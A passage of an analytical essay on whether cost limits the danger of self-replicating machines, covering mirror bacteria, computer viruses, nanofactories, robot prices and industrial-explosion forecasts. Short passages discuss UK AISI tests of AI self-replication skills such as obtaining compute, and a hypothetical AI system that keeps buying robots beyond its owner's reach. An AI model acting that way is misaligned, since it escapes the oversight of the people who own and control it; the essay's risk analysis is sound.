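A mirror bacterium would be much harder to make than a xenobot, but its surroundings might supply everything it needed. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life makes its proteins from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because its steps are too small to reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, but people might eventually build one.

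Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The paper had 38 authors in nine countries, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute, and came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Some of the authors had themselves had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most initially doubted that such bacteria could pose a major risk.

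Adamala and colleagues worry that immune systems might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, or respond to it too weakly, because living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume it. It could feed on nutrients that have no handedness, which the researchers judged to be plentiful enough in many environments. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

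The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody has ever observed a mirror organism. It comes from established biology and from experiments with single molecules, in which mirror proteins, for example, did not reliably cause the body to produce antibodies. A mirror bacterium could use fewer of the nutrients around it than a normal bacterium could, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. British government advisers noted that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting normal cells, according to a Russian-language news report, KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. These are reasons to doubt that the worst case is the most likely. But Adamala and colleagues argue that even a mirror bacterium that could invade only a few ecosystems might do irreversible harm.

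Adamala and colleagues estimated that creating mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. They saw this delay as time to prevent the first success rather than as reassurance, because they did not expect the difficulty to last after that success. Scientists could engineer a mirror bacterium to depend on a molecule that does not exist in nature, deliberately giving it a vitamin part, one it needs but cannot make. But evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and once a safe version existed, making another without the safeguard would be comparatively straightforward.

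They were also much less hopeful than Freitas about defence. They thought people could develop antibiotics and resistant crops, but could not deploy them across the biosphere quickly enough to stop bacteria that were spreading and evolving. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) also concludes that prevention is the only reliable defence. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND's researchers add that there may be few reliable warning signs before the first mirror organism exists. Unless governments decided to look for unusual orders for parts, those orders would therefore give much less protection than the argument from cost requires.

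Governments have started to act, mostly by withholding money. In 2025 President Trump ordered US funding agencies to pause or review research that might make pathogens more dangerous, and called for a new policy. That policy, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for several kinds of high-risk research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes a footnote that extends the prohibition to creating mirror organisms. Institutions that break the rules can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), and agencies have up to 120 days to publish detailed guidance.

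A funding ban does not make the work illegal. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reported in September that no government had yet passed a law against mirror-life research, and that the White House would need Congress to approve its planned controls on privately funded work. It also reported that scientists disagreed about banning the research at this stage. In it, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules for dangerous pathogens, said the policy as a whole could prove too lax or too strict. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, wrote that governments had not yet set out policy responses, although the United States had released its policy three days earlier.

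The disagreement is mostly about when to impose a ban and how broad it should be. Adamala and colleagues do not want to restrict most work on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly.

### Programs

A computer can copy a program in moments at little cost. In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin give several reasons for regarding software as the most pressing near-term risk. Software is the most active area of research on self-replication, and many of the researchers want their programs to evolve. Software can also cause physical damage. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm believed to have damaged equipment at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities.

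Once someone has written a computer virus, people who could not have written it themselves can release copies. Freitas and Merkle recount a visit that the journalist Clive Thompson made in 2004 to an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator on his website. Thompson named his virus and answered a few questions about what it should do, and the generator produced a finished three-kilobyte file. According to Thompson, the most skilled virus writers often published their code but did not release the viruses. The people who did release them often had only a vague idea of how they worked.

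A virus also avoids most of the cost of running its copies, because the owners of infected computers pay for the electricity and hardware. An advanced AI model is much larger and may need expensive specialised chips. It could be copied as easily as any other file, but each copy would do nothing without a suitable computer. The number of such computers, and how well their owners guard them, would limit the number of working copies.

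The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has studied whether models have the skills they would need to replicate themselves, such as obtaining computing power. In 2025 it reported that models were getting better at these tasks in simplified tests, but were unlikely to succeed if they tried to replicate in real-world conditions. That judgement was about the models of the time and may not hold for later ones.

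Success at separate tasks can exaggerate how close a model is to copying itself, because it would have to complete all of them in a row. A model with an independent 60% chance of completing each of five steps would complete all five in about 8% of attempts. If a robot with that success rate used up $100 of parts on every attempt, each copy would cost nearly $1,300 on average. A program needs only more computer time to try again, unless a failed attempt leads someone to shut it down. A low success rate is therefore better protection against physical machines than against software.

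### Who supplies the parts

A population of self-replicating machines that needs bought parts grows only while someone keeps paying for them. If the machines can get their parts free from their surroundings, the builder pays only for the first machine, however many copies follow. Copying can then continue even if the builder doesn't want more, and suppliers can't stop it by refusing orders.

The first success can also make a replicator cheaper for other builders to produce. A second group can copy a program's file without rewriting it. It could grow a bacterium from a sample, or make its own using the first group's published methods. Even a builder with neither a file nor a sample would know that such a replicator was possible.

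Where the surroundings supply the parts, the cost barrier therefore protects people only until the first replicator works. Computers supply what programs need, and nature supplies what ordinary bacteria need. Nature might also supply the parts for mirror bacteria and, if the chemistry can be made to work, for molecular machines. It does not supply them for xenobots, which stop multiplying when researchers stop adding cells, or for any robot built so far. For a larger machine, a city may be a better source of parts than a forest, because it is full of discarded appliances with working motors and chips.

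## Would anyone build a dangerous replicator on purpose?

A machine that could live off a forest or a city would need abilities that a factory owner has no reason to pay for. Phoenix and Drexler based *Safe exponential manufacturing* on this point and concluded that nobody would make a runaway replicator by accident, and that few people would have much reason to make one deliberately.

### What a factory can leave out

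The paper is about machines that build with molecules. The robot arms in the desktop factory that Phoenix and Drexler describe do not have to carry the factory's blueprints or move around. They also do not have to break down wood or rock, because the owner supplies purified chemicals. A runaway replicator would have to do all of this and be tough enough to survive outdoors.

Each extra ability makes the machine less efficient. A machine that carries its own blueprints, for example, has to build a computer and a set of blueprints for every copy. *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers*, a 2005 blog post from one of Drexler's colleagues at the Foresight Institute, illustrates this with tiny machines that hunt down a new germ. Suppose the hunting parts take half an hour to build and the self-copying parts take another half an hour. One self-copying hunter would need 30 doublings,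 or 30 hours, to become a billion. In half an hour, a factory with a billion robot arms could make a billion hunters that cannot copy themselves.

This comparison favors the factory because it assumes the billion arms have already been built. If the factory stayed the same size, the self-copying hunters would overtake its total output after about 36 hours. But the factory could also make more arms, which would multiply faster than the hunters because they are simpler. Similarly, the body makes red blood cells, which cannot copy themselves, in the bone marrow.

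A manufacturer therefore has no economic motive to build free-range replicators. Phoenix and Drexler use the same list of missing abilities to argue against accidents, since no single fault could supply them all. Even the early machines used to develop the factory would be tools that cannot operate by themselves, according to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths*. The argument against accidents is convincing for a factory that starts with none of the abilities, but it would be less so for a machine that already had most of them for some other reason.

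The argument does not rule out someone building a dangerous replicator on purpose, which is why Phoenix and Drexler wanted a ban. They worried more about non-replicating weapons, because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that the chief danger was what people would choose to do with the technology amid economic and strategic competition.

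Phoenix gave examples ten years later in *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell. They included mosquito-like machines that deliver a deadly substance and objects that alter the local climate by concentrating sunlight. A factory that copied itself in a day could become a billion factories in a month, all able to make weapons. In The Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo*, Phoenix described such weapons as faster than grey goo and "much more controllable, hence easier to justify using".

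The first premise of the argument from cost is that large-scale danger requires machines to multiply outside human control. If Phoenix is right, that premise is too narrow, because his billion factories would multiply under their owner's control, using chemicals the owner supplied. Nobody knows whether such factories are possible. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found no scientific consensus. An earlier report from the US National Academy of Sciences was inconclusive, and one from Britain's Royal Society was dismissive.

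### Who would want one?

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that somebody may build a machine even if it is inefficient and unnecessary. Phoenix and Drexler's phrase "little incentive" describes manufacturers well, but other builders have different motives.

A state usually wants weapons that it can aim and stop. Grey goo would eat the attacker's crops as well as the enemy's, and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology saw essentially no military value in it, except perhaps for blackmail. An army might be more interested in a replicator that ate only rubber or road tar, the kind that Freitas considered the highest near-term risk, though it could still spread to the army's own roads.

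States might also want replicators for defence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued to Drexler's colleague that people would need them to fight malicious ones. The colleague answered that factories could respond faster, which seems right if there are enough factories near the outbreak. But fear of a rival can lead states to build far more than they could sensibly use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War.

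A weapon that nobody can stop may appeal to a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology also worried about irresponsible hobbyists, because so many people have released computer viruses with little to gain.

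In 2014, Phoenix still thought that grey goo would serve no practical purpose, but he expected that someone would eventually try to make it. He also had some hope, because biotechnology has many dangerous uses that nobody has pursued, and petrol, which might once have sounded terrifying, did not become a major threat as a weapon.

How well a weak incentive protects against dangerous replicators depends on how many people could build one. Suppose that anyone able to build one has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. If only 100 organisations are able to, we should expect one attempt every 10,000 years on average, but if ten million people are able to, we should expect ten a year. A weak incentive is therefore good protection only while high cost keeps the number of capable builders small.

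Builders in space have a commercial reason to want most of the capabilities that Phoenix and Drexler's factory leaves out. On Earth it is cheaper to buy purified chemicals than to build a machine that can process rock, but on the Moon, where those chemicals would have to arrive by rocket, it may be cheaper to use the rock, as the NASA team planned to do. A lunar factory could still get its instructions from Earth, since a radio signal takes little more than a second to arrive. A self-replicating probe at another star would have to carry its own instructions, because a signal would take years.

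These machines would be far away, and a factory designed for lunar soil and a vacuum might not work on Earth. But engineers building them for a legitimate purpose would have solved many of the problems that make a free-range replicator hard to design, and someone who wanted a dangerous version could start from their work.

### An individual, a company and a state

Cost is a bigger obstacle for some builders than for others. An individual might have $100,000 to spend, a company $1 billion and a state $20 billion. The state's budget is roughly what the Manhattan Project cost, which Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars.

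Suppose first that anyone can use an existing design for free, so each builder only has to buy parts. The table shows how many copies each builder could afford at $100 per copy and at $1,400, which is roughly what the materials for a seven-link Truss Link robot cost.

| Builder | Budget | Copies at $100 | Copies at $1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $100,000 | 1,000 | About 70 |
| Company | $1 billion | 10 million | About 710,000 |
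| State | $20 billion | 200 million | About 14 million |

The cost of parts would keep an individual from building a large population of replicators, even if the design were free. It would not stop a company or a state, though their suppliers would probably notice the orders.

If the machine can find its own parts, its builder pays only for the first copy, and nobody knows how much that would cost. For molecular machines, Phoenix thought that a well-planned project among hobbyists and academics had a reasonable chance of producing simple computer-controlled molecular tools within five years. He did not expect it to produce a factory soon, because that would take too many resources and too much coordination. A secret government programme might succeed in as little as ten years. He argued that outsiders might not notice it, because it could hire capable scientists whose absence from the journals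 would attract no attention.

Drexler also thought that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed, but the other experts GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer. Phoenix estimated that the world was spending only about $1 million a year on this kind of manufacturing in 2014, excluding any secret projects. Slow progress on that budget is weak evidence of what a state could do. The physicist Richard Jones, who was more sceptical than Drexler, estimated that $150 million over ten years would significantly grow the field. A large company could afford that, though the money would not necessarily produce a working factory.

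For now, cost alone is enough to stop an individual. A company might be able to pay, but it would want a return, and a runaway replicator gives it nothing to sell. This lack of incentive is a weaker restraint on a company that wants to mine asteroids. A state has the money and can wait decades for a result, so cost would delay it but might not stop it. The main obstacles for a state are that nobody knows how to build the machine and that other weapons look more useful.

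The history of nuclear weapons fits this pattern up to a point. According to Bostrom, nine states have them, and no other kind of organisation is believed to have ever had one. But price explains only part of this. Nielsen cites an estimate that a B83, a much later American bomb, cost $4.9 million in 1996 dollars, including its development. Thousands of companies could afford that, but states don't sell bombs, and companies can't easily make one because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to produce and governments control who gets them. A free-range replicator would have no similar bottleneck, unlike a robot that needs advanced chips.

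### Two nanofactories

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall thinks that people worry too much about whether a machine can copy itself. The Foresight Institute's comparison of two kinds of desktop nanofactory comes from him. A chemical factory makes its own building blocks from cylinders of acetylene, while a block factory only assembles blocks that its owner has bought in cassettes.

The block factory is easier to make self-replicating. Hall guesses that the chemical factory would need about 100 times as much machinery to build all its own parts in addition to blocks. The two factories can make the same range of products, and their supplies would cost about the same. The chemical factory can make a block factory, but neither can make a chemical factory.

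Hall then asks which factory would do more to help a government such as Iran's develop its own nanotechnology. He picks the chemical factory, although it cannot copy itself. A government with only a block factory would depend on whoever sold the blocks, whereas the chemical factory uses acetylene, a common industrial gas. Hall concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse.

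The example is good evidence that a machine can be dangerous without copying itself, and that a machine that copies itself from a kit can be fairly harmless. But Hall's conclusion goes further than his example, which is only about abuse. A faulty program could make a block factory keep copying itself until the cassettes ran out, but the same fault could not make a chemical factory multiply.

Self-replication also matters to the government in his example. If its chemical factory makes one product a day, it will have 30 products after a month. If the factory could copy itself in a day, the government could have Phoenix's billion factories in that month. To get there, its engineers would have to use the chemical factory to develop a system that can make more chemical factories from acetylene, and that system would be a replicator. The stolen machine is valuable to the government largely because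 it brings it closer to self-replication.

Both of Hall's factories also run on supplies that somebody has to buy, so comparing them doesn't show how dangerous a machine that feeds itself would be. A more useful test would be what a machine needs to make a copy and who can withhold it. By that test, the block factory is safer than it sounds because suppliers can cut it off, but a free-range replicator, which feeds itself, is as dangerous as people feared.

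### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear scientist of the time, had dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was annoyed, and soon thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

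Bostrom writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Had it been easy, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but to persuade other physicists to stop publishing he would have had to tell them why. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the banned physicists would have worked out the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been lost to extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen.

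Nobody in 1933 could have known that making a nuclear bomb would be hard. Bombs are expensive because the known ways of making the material are expensive. Nielsen shows that the energy released doesn't explain the price, since a kilotonne's worth would cost around $50,000 as electricity. Robots are likewise expensive to copy because of how we currently make motors and chips. Bacteria copy themselves from ordinary molecules in less than an hour, so no law of physics requires copying to be expensive. Any safety that comes from the difficulty of copying therefore depends on current technology, which research may change.

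The difficulty needed to keep people safe from a weapon also depends on how much harm one success would do. Bostrom imagines a world in which five semi-skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year, and most cities might survive there. If those five people could make a germ that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years. A free-range replicator that nobody could stop would be more like the germ, because one working machine might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

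People might be able to build something that devours the biosphere, even though nature has not produced such a thing in billions of years. Nielsen makes a similar case about imaginary forms of water that would turn all other water into themselves. Chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, he argues, whereas someone who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones. Mirror bacteria illustrate his point, since evolution could not reach them in small steps but chemists might.

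In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claims that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by theoretical lethality per dollar and found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equal, and that heavier weapons needed large support teams. Hanson also worries that extreme, unlikely cases lead to bad policy, and cites policymakers' poor response to frightening nanotechnology scenarios as an example.

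Hanson's point is reassuring about robots that need bought parts because, as with other weapons, building more of them costs more. It is less reassuring about a free-range replicator, which finds its own parts, because the damage would no longer depend on what the attacker could spend. One of Hanson's readers objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. Unlike a stolen bomb, a stolen free-range replicator could soon multiply to as many as its surroundings will support.

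Hanson is still right to ask for evidence, and Bostrom leaves open whether any technology would make devastation almost certain under present forms of government. But a trend may not give much warning. Data on the destructive power of weapons would have shown nothing unusual on the morning of Szilard's walk, twelve years before an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima.

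## Which fabrication costs have fallen, and which have not?

Humanoid robots have become much cheaper to buy. The Chinese robot maker Unitree charged an average of 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) for a humanoid in 2023, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Its average price fell to 167,600 yuan (about $24,000 at the same exchange rate) in the first three quarters of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). By August 2026, Unitree's cheapest humanoid started at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300).

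A machine that copied itself would still incur the cost of making a robot, and that cost seems to have fallen much less than the price. 郑 reported in *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026) that Unitree's gross margin on humanoids (the share of the price left after paying for production) fell from 87.67% in 2023 to 63.18% in 2025. At those margins, the average cost of making a robot fell by only about 16%, from about 73,000 yuan to about 62,000 yuan, while the price fell by 72%. The cost fell this little even though Unitree's main model in 2025 was a smaller one.

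This comparison is rough, because the 2023 average is based on very few robots. Unitree's humanoid revenue that year was 2.97 million yuan, as 张 reported in *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (2026), which is five robots at the average price. The company's robot dogs are better evidence of falling costs. It sold 33,294 of them between 2023 and 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Their margin rose from 43.71% to 56.72% while prices fell, so the cost of making them must have fallen faster than the price. Unitree's finance director attributed this mainly to better production methods, and partly to lower purchasing costs as volumes grew.

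### The parts of the cost

The cost of a copy consists of materials, shaping parts, assembly, precision components and chips. Materials matter least. Metal prices rise and fall, but mining makes up only about 1% of output in the automated economy that Damon Binder describes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

Shaping plastic has become very cheap. Manufacturers now sell ready-built desktop printers for less than €350, which is what the materials for the second RepRap printer cost. Shaping metal accurately still takes heavier and more expensive machines.

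Robots can do some of the assembly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) valued the world's new industrial robots, mostly arms, at a record $16.7 billion a year. If that figure covers the 542,000 robots the federation counted for 2024 in *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), the average robot cost about $31,000. That price excludes programming, a large expense because engineers have traditionally had to program every motion of an arm in advance. Binder expects AI to remove much of that expense by letting robots see what they are doing and adjust.

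Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and had a record 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China's statistics office counted over 635,000 made in China between January and July 2026, according to Fronda's *Fabryka przyszłości już działa*. The two bodies probably count different ranges of machines, so the Chinese figure does not show that world output doubled in a year. People still do most factory work, with a world average of 152 robots per 10,000 employees.

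Precision components have become cheaper for companies that make them in large numbers. Unitree's chairman, Wang Xingxing, credits much of the company's cost advantage to designing and making its own motors and drives. The scarcest components are reducers, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong rotation a joint needs. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 of them.

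*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares the world's output of each component with the number that a humanoid needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which are used in load-bearing joints. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids if every reducer goes to them. The supply of servo motors is enough for about 4.5 million humanoids. Cameras and bearings would not be a problem, since factories make 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year.

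A part that is cheap to buy can still be very hard for a replicator to make. A robot company, unlike a replicator, can order its bearings from a factory that makes millions. This kind of mass production accounts for most of the recent fall in robot prices. It has lowered the marginal cost of a robot without bringing any robot much closer to making all its own parts.

Chip factories have become more expensive. A plant for the most advanced chips now costs more than $10 billion. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of these chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply the machines it needs to print the finest circuits. The chips can still be cheap because each plant makes so many of them. If a $10 billion plant made 200 million chips before it became obsolete, building it would add $50 to the cost of each chip. A replicator that had to make its own chips would have to copy the plant.

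Some of a robot's chips are much easier to get than others. A motor controller can use an older kind of chip that many companies make, but a robot that runs a large AI model on board needs a more advanced chip that far fewer companies could supply.

### Factories where robots help to build robots

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou. Some of the company's own robots work there, unloading pallets and moving materials alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026). The factory also uses robot arms, rotating workbenches and driverless vehicles. Its planned capacity is more than 10,000 robots a year.

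Mixnews's *Роботы делают роботов* (2026), an article from Latvia, points out that this capacity is a design figure the factory has yet to prove, and that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do. The ten minutes in Gasgoo's headline is the planned interval between one finished robot and the next, not the time needed to build one, since many robots can be on the line at once. Testing alone takes more than four hours per robot, according to Fronda.

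At the end of 2025, UBTECH said it could make more than 6,000 full-size humanoids a year. In the first half of 2026 it sold 921, less than a third of what that capacity would allow in six months. Most of the 16,123 humanoids it sold in that period were smaller models. The full-size robots, which are meant for factory work, brought in 590 million yuan, or about 640,000 yuan ($92,000) each. They therefore sold for far more than the average Unitree humanoid.

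Other companies report similar progress. A line in Foshan is designed to make one humanoid every 30 minutes with 92% of its key processes automated, according to People's Daily's *Automated humanoids production line in place*. In November 2026, Xinhua's *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* reported that PrimeBOT had built its 10,000th humanoid two weeks after its 5,000th, and that its daily assembly capacity had risen from 10 to 240 robots in 37 days. But at 240 a day, the company would have built only 3,360 robots in those two weeks, not 5,000, so its capacity must have been higher or the figures must measure different things.

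Robots in these factories reduce the labour needed for each copy, but they carry boxes of motors rather than make the motors. Fang Jianxin, a vice-president of UBTECH, told reporters that mass production could not exist without China's supply chain. For now, his statement supports the premise that copying depends on outside suppliers.

### When everything but the chip is cheap

Suppose a robot costs $20,000 to make, and every cost except that of the chips falls by 90%. The figures in this table are invented.

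| Part of the cost | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | $1,000 | $100 |
| Shaping parts | $4,000 | $400 |
| Assembly | $5,000 | $500 |
| Precision components | $9,000 | $900 |
| Chips | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $20,000 | $2,900 |

The robot's total cost has fallen by more than 85%, but chips have gone from 5% of it to about a third. The chips cost $1,000, so the robot would still cost that much if everything else became free. It also needs as many chips as before, so whoever makes them can still stop the copying by refusing to sell. Cheaper robots may make chips a more visible bottleneck because more people will be ordering them.

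A supplier's power to stop the copying depends on how hard it is to replace, and a part's price is a poor guide to that. A $5 chip that only one factory can make gives its maker more control than a $5,000 gearbox available from fifty companies. Reducer suppliers are becoming easier to replace. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, because making reducers requires micrometre rather than nanometre accuracy and no clean room. Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits than the established Japanese ones. A reducer shortage may therefore slow growth in robot production for a few years, but it is unlikely to give anyone lasting control over that production.

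### When a machine pays for its own copy

A fall in cost can also make a machine population start growing, even if the machines themselves don't improve. Suppose each machine earns its owner $20,000 a year after running costs and lasts five years, for a total of $100,000. If a copy costs $100,000, the owner can buy one replacement for each machine, which keeps the population the same size. If the cost falls below that, the same earnings can buy more than one replacement per machine on average, and the population can grow.

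If a copy costs $20,000, each machine can pay for a new one every year. A fifth of the machines wear out each year, so the population grows at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 per year and doubles in about ten months. In general, if a machine earns *e* dollars a year, lasts *L* years and costs *c* dollars to copy, the growth rate is

*e*/*c* − 1/*L*.

This is the earlier growth equation, with the time to build a copy replaced by the time to earn its price.

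| Cost of a copy | Copies each machine can pay for | Growth rate per year | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.67 | −0.07 | Halves in about 10 years |
| $100,000 | 1 | 0 | Stays the same |
| $80,000 | 1.25 | 0.05 | Doubles in about 14 years |
| $50,000 | 2 | 0.2 | Doubles in about 3.5 years |
| $20,000 | 5 | 0.8 | Doubles in about 10 months |
| $10,000 | 10 | 1.8 | Doubles in about 5 months |

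A fivefold fall in cost from $500,000 to $100,000 would produce no growth, but another fivefold fall, to $20,000, would produce fast growth. Someone who judged the danger by counting machines could therefore see no increase for years while costs fell.

Cheap machines also do not need to last long. At $20,000 a copy, a machine that works for just over a year can pay for its replacement. Dercuano, an online collection of technical notes, argues that once self-copying machines are cheap, durability matters less and designers can trade some of it for other advantages. It suggests aiming for a machine that copies itself in 24 hours and lasts for eight replications, or about eight days.

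The population in this example would grow at the same rate if no machine built anything and the owner ordered every copy from a factory, as most people who want a 3D printer do. This rate assumes the owner spends all the earnings on copies. If the owner kept half, the growth rate at $20,000 a copy would be 0.3, and the population would take 2.3 years to double.

Some humanoids already cost about $20,000, but it is much less clear that they can earn that much in a year. Denain and Rivière write that most of them cannot yet do much useful work, and that people buy them mainly for research and marketing. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, assuming it works around the clock and replaces a $30-an-hour worker. No robot on sale has been shown to do this across a wide range of jobs. If better AI made existing robots capable of it, the robot population could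 start growing quickly even if fabrication costs stayed the same.

Earnings may also fall as the machines multiply. If so many robots compete for the same work that each earns only $4,000 a year, a $20,000 robot that lasts five years again earns only enough to replace itself. Unitree describes a similar risk in its draft prospectus (2026), warning that falling demand for rented robots could lead to a price war. The company's revenue grew more than tenfold between 2023 and 2025, but growth slowed to 68% in the first quarter of 2026, and profit excluding one-off items was 53% lower than a year earlier. A price war would lower robot prices, but it would also leave manufacturers less money for new factories.

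### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

Some researchers expect robots to become good enough to start this kind of growth across the whole economy. Researchers at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, describe three stages in *The industrial explosion* (2025). AI first directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and factories become able to copy themselves about once a year using current physical technology. In the last stage, very small machines build things at close to the limits of physics. In a later Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources might impose.

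Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, reached a similar figure for robot factories from US government statistics. Input–output tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds. Binder assumed that AI could do all the work people do, and replaced the workers in his model with robots and computers. He calculated how fast production could grow if the economy reinvested its output in more machines, factories and robots. He used von Neumann's method for finding the maximum growth rate of an economy that produces all its own inputs.

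Binder found that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. An ordinary economy cannot grow this way because it would run out of workers for new factories, but the economy Binder modeled can build workers too. He used production methods from 2017 and assumed no new inventions, so he probably underestimated growth.

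The growth would start slowly, because there are few robots now and few machines to make them. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double its production. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

He considers several objections. Even a large rise in mining costs would barely slow growth, because mining is such a small part of output. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold, and burning much more coal and gas would damage the climate. Switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. Demand would last a long time, since giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

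Permits are harder to dismiss. According to Denain and Rivière, a factory takes six to nine months to build in China if cost doesn't matter, but usually more than two years in Western countries. An economy cannot double every year if its factories take two years to build. Binder agrees that regulation would slow growth, but thinks growth would be very hard to stop, because any state or country that refused the robots would fall behind one that allowed them. This is plausible, but it assumes that the permissive country can get everything it needs.

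That assumption matters most for chips. Binder finds that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow the growth of an automated economy, because they are a small share of output. But his tables measure inputs in dollars, so they cannot show what happens if a supplier refuses to sell. A robot cannot be finished without its chips, even if they make up only 1% of its cost. Binder's economy avoids this problem because it contains every industry, including its own chip plants, which makes it close to the LessWrong post's idea of a replicator as large as the entire economy.

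Denain and Rivière look at a shorter period and mostly leave out robots that build robots. They estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. They do not trust this trend because it starts from so few robots, so they ask instead what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. In the most comparable cases, sudden demand during past wars multiplied the yearly growth factor of production by 1.4 to 2.2. After checking how fast factories and supplies of parts could grow, they conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They call 5 to 10 million plausible and think that more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

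Even this growth would be easy to notice, because making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, 40,000 people to build the factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

### From a boom to a runaway population

All of these forecasts start with companies building robots for profit. People own the machines, decide how much to reinvest, and buy chips and electricity from other people. Machines under human control could still be dangerous. Binder warns that a country with a two-year lead could produce four times as much as its rival and use that capacity to make weapons, much as Phoenix feared with nanofactories. But low costs alone would not let machines multiply outside human control.

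Software would first have to control the spending. Suppose a mining company lets an AI system order another robot whenever it predicts that the robot will earn more than it costs. The robots multiply without anyone approving each copy, although the owner can still close the account. To continue after the account closed, the system would need money or supplies the owner could not reach, and suppliers that did not know or care who was ordering. If the suppliers were automated too, there might be no person in the chain to notice.

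People would also have to lose the ability to withhold their work. Binder considers robots that can do 19 of every 20 tasks. He thinks production could then grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one. By then, he thinks, somebody would probably have automated that task too. While people still do it, they can stop the growth by refusing to work. But companies would have a strong commercial reason to automate it, because a shortage of workers would be limiting their profits.

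## Do machines that design machines remove the difficulty?

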